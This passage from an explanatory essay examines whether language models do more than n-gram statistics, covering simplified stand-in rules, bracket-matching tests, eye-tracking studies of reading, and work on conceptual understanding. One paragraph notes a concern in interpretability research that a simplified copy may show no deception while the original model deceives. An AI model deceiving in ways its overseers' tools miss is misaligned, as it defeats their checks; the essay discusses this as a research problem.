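A test with computer code gave similar results. When larger models were trained on Java functions, their simplified versions were less faithful to them on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The drop was larger for predictions that depend on one specific earlier feature, such as matching a bracket, than for those with several local clues.

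These stand-ins were more likely than n-gram rules to resemble the original network, because the researchers built them from its parts. Nguyen tested his rules only on held-out documents from the same two collections as the training text. No published study appears to have measured how agreement with his rules changes on unfamiliar kinds of text. A first test would run the TinyStories transformer and its rules on a set of news reports, with the rules fixed in advance.

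Two networks can give the same output through different algorithms, so a mechanism found in a simplified copy of a network may not exist in the original. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list this general problem as unsolved in research on the inner workings of neural networks. They worry most about the opposite case, in which researchers find no sign of deception in the copy and conclude that the original is safe.

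### Testing the ceiling

The bracket experiment also bears on the ceiling claim. If the 20 bracket types are equally common, a rule that uses only the last seven tokens can guess which type to close with only about 5 percent accuracy, because the opening bracket comes before those tokens. The transformer was nearly perfect on new patterns and right about 75 percent of the time on strings nested more deeply than any it had trained on.

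Longer rules wouldn't necessarily help. A rule that kept the bracket from 14 positions back and replaced everything since with wildcards could favour the right answer, but selecting that rule requires knowing which bracket to close. Choosing the rule after seeing the transformer's answer would supply that information. The descriptive claim could then look true of a system that does something no fixed n-gram rule can.

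Larger models exceed the ceiling in ways that matter more to their users. A solution to a competition mathematics problem has to stay relevant to the problem long after the problem's text is outside the last seven tokens. The Qwen Pilot Team's model solved many such problems after reinforcement learning. GPT-5.4 also did well on the sentences in Yang and colleagues' tests that a 5-gram model got wrong.

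Such systems have had training beyond next-token prediction, such as this reinforcement learning or the further training that companies give their assistants. Their results refute the ceiling claim for the finished systems, but they don't show how much next-token prediction achieves alone. Smaller models are better evidence of that. The bracket transformer learned only to predict the next token, and so did the small transformer that beat a 5-gram model on most of Yang and colleagues' grammar rules.

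### Readers who resemble n-gram models

People's reading also follows n-gram statistics in one respect. Michaelov and Levy used eye-movement recordings of 470 people reading short passages and 14 people reading a novel. The time a reader's eyes stayed on a word was most closely related to the word's frequency and to how often it follows the word before it. Counts of longer sequences predicted this time less well.

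They then followed language models through training. For the Pythia models, the similarity of their predictions to pair counts rose and fell with their success at predicting how long readers first spent on a word, with a correlation of 0.99 for the passages and 0.97 for the novel. These correlations are across models and stages of training, so they don't mean that pair counts predict reading times almost perfectly.

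Michaelov and Levy suggest that timing explains the result. Readers spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word on average, but the brain response associated with retrieving its meaning comes 300 to 500 milliseconds after they first see it. Their eyes therefore often have to move on before they have worked out how the word fits the sentence, and a rough guess from the previous word may be all they have by then. Michaelov and Levy don't offer this as a complete account of reading, and they note that more powerful models predict some other measures of language processing better.

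Simple counts can closely track one measurement of a system that does much else the measurement misses. Human readers are an example, and few people would conclude that they are n-gram tables. High agreement between n-gram rules and a language model's predictions therefore doesn't show that the model does nothing more than apply such rules.

The comparison with human reading times doesn't show that a language model does anything more than statistics. We have plenty of other evidence that readers understand what they read, since they can discuss it, act on it and notice when it is wrong. The two sides disagree partly about whether similar behaviour is good evidence that a model understands. Reading time is also not a prediction. For a closer comparison, researchers could ask people to guess each next word of the TinyStories test set and count how often the best-fitting n-gram rule made the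 same guess.

### Statistics over categories

A defender of the deflationary view could widen the meaning of "statistics" to include rules over categories of words. Nguyen suggests such rules might describe how a leading model writes a rhyming poem about mathematics.

For the story about Roxy, such a rule might pool the counts for all animals:

P("named" | "lived a" + animal) = (times "lived a", any animal and "named" occur in a row) ÷ (times "lived a" and any animal occur in a row)

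This could remove the mismatch after "lived a rhinoceros", where only the transformer predicted "named".

But a rule that counts animals needs a way to decide which words name them. "Bat" names an animal in a story about a cave but not in a story about baseball, so the rule has to use the context before it can count. Most of the difficulty is then in sorting the words rather than counting them. The next step would be statistics over relations. The rule that a closing bracket matches the most recent open one also describes a regularity in the training text, and one could count how often it holds.

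If "statistics" includes all of this, it covers any regularity that a system could learn from examples. A person who picks up grammar by listening would also be doing statistics. The descriptive and mechanism claims would then be true of almost any successful learner, so they would give no reason to think less of a model's competence. The n-gram version of the claim is more useful because it can be tested. It implies that a model should do badly when the wording is new or the relevant word is far away, but transformers did well in those conditions on several of the tests above.

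The dispute over the remaining claim, that the model has no understanding, is partly about words. Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, and they describe three levels of it. From lowest to highest, these are having concepts, tracking facts about the world, and finding a principle that unifies many facts. As an example of a concept, they cite work on Claude 3 Sonnet that found an internal pattern of activity for the Golden Gate Bridge, which responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. The model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" when researchers amplified this pattern far beyond its normal range and asked the model about its physical form.

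A pattern that unites many descriptions of one thing is close to what Nguyen would need for statistics over categories. Beckmann and Queloz call it conceptual understanding. A sceptic can reply that any efficient predictor will contain quantities that correlate with what its text describes, and that correlation doesn't make those quantities about the things described. Beckmann and Queloz answer that the pattern also affects what the model writes, and that training selected it because that effect was useful. Whether this is enough depends on one's theory of meaning, and the agreement figure would be the same either way.

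Beckmann and Queloz argue that models use n-gram statistics and other shallow shortcuts alongside the more general mechanisms, so the useful question is which of them produces the answer to a given task. This matters for how far to trust a model, since it may answer one question by applying a general rule and the next by completing a familiar phrase.
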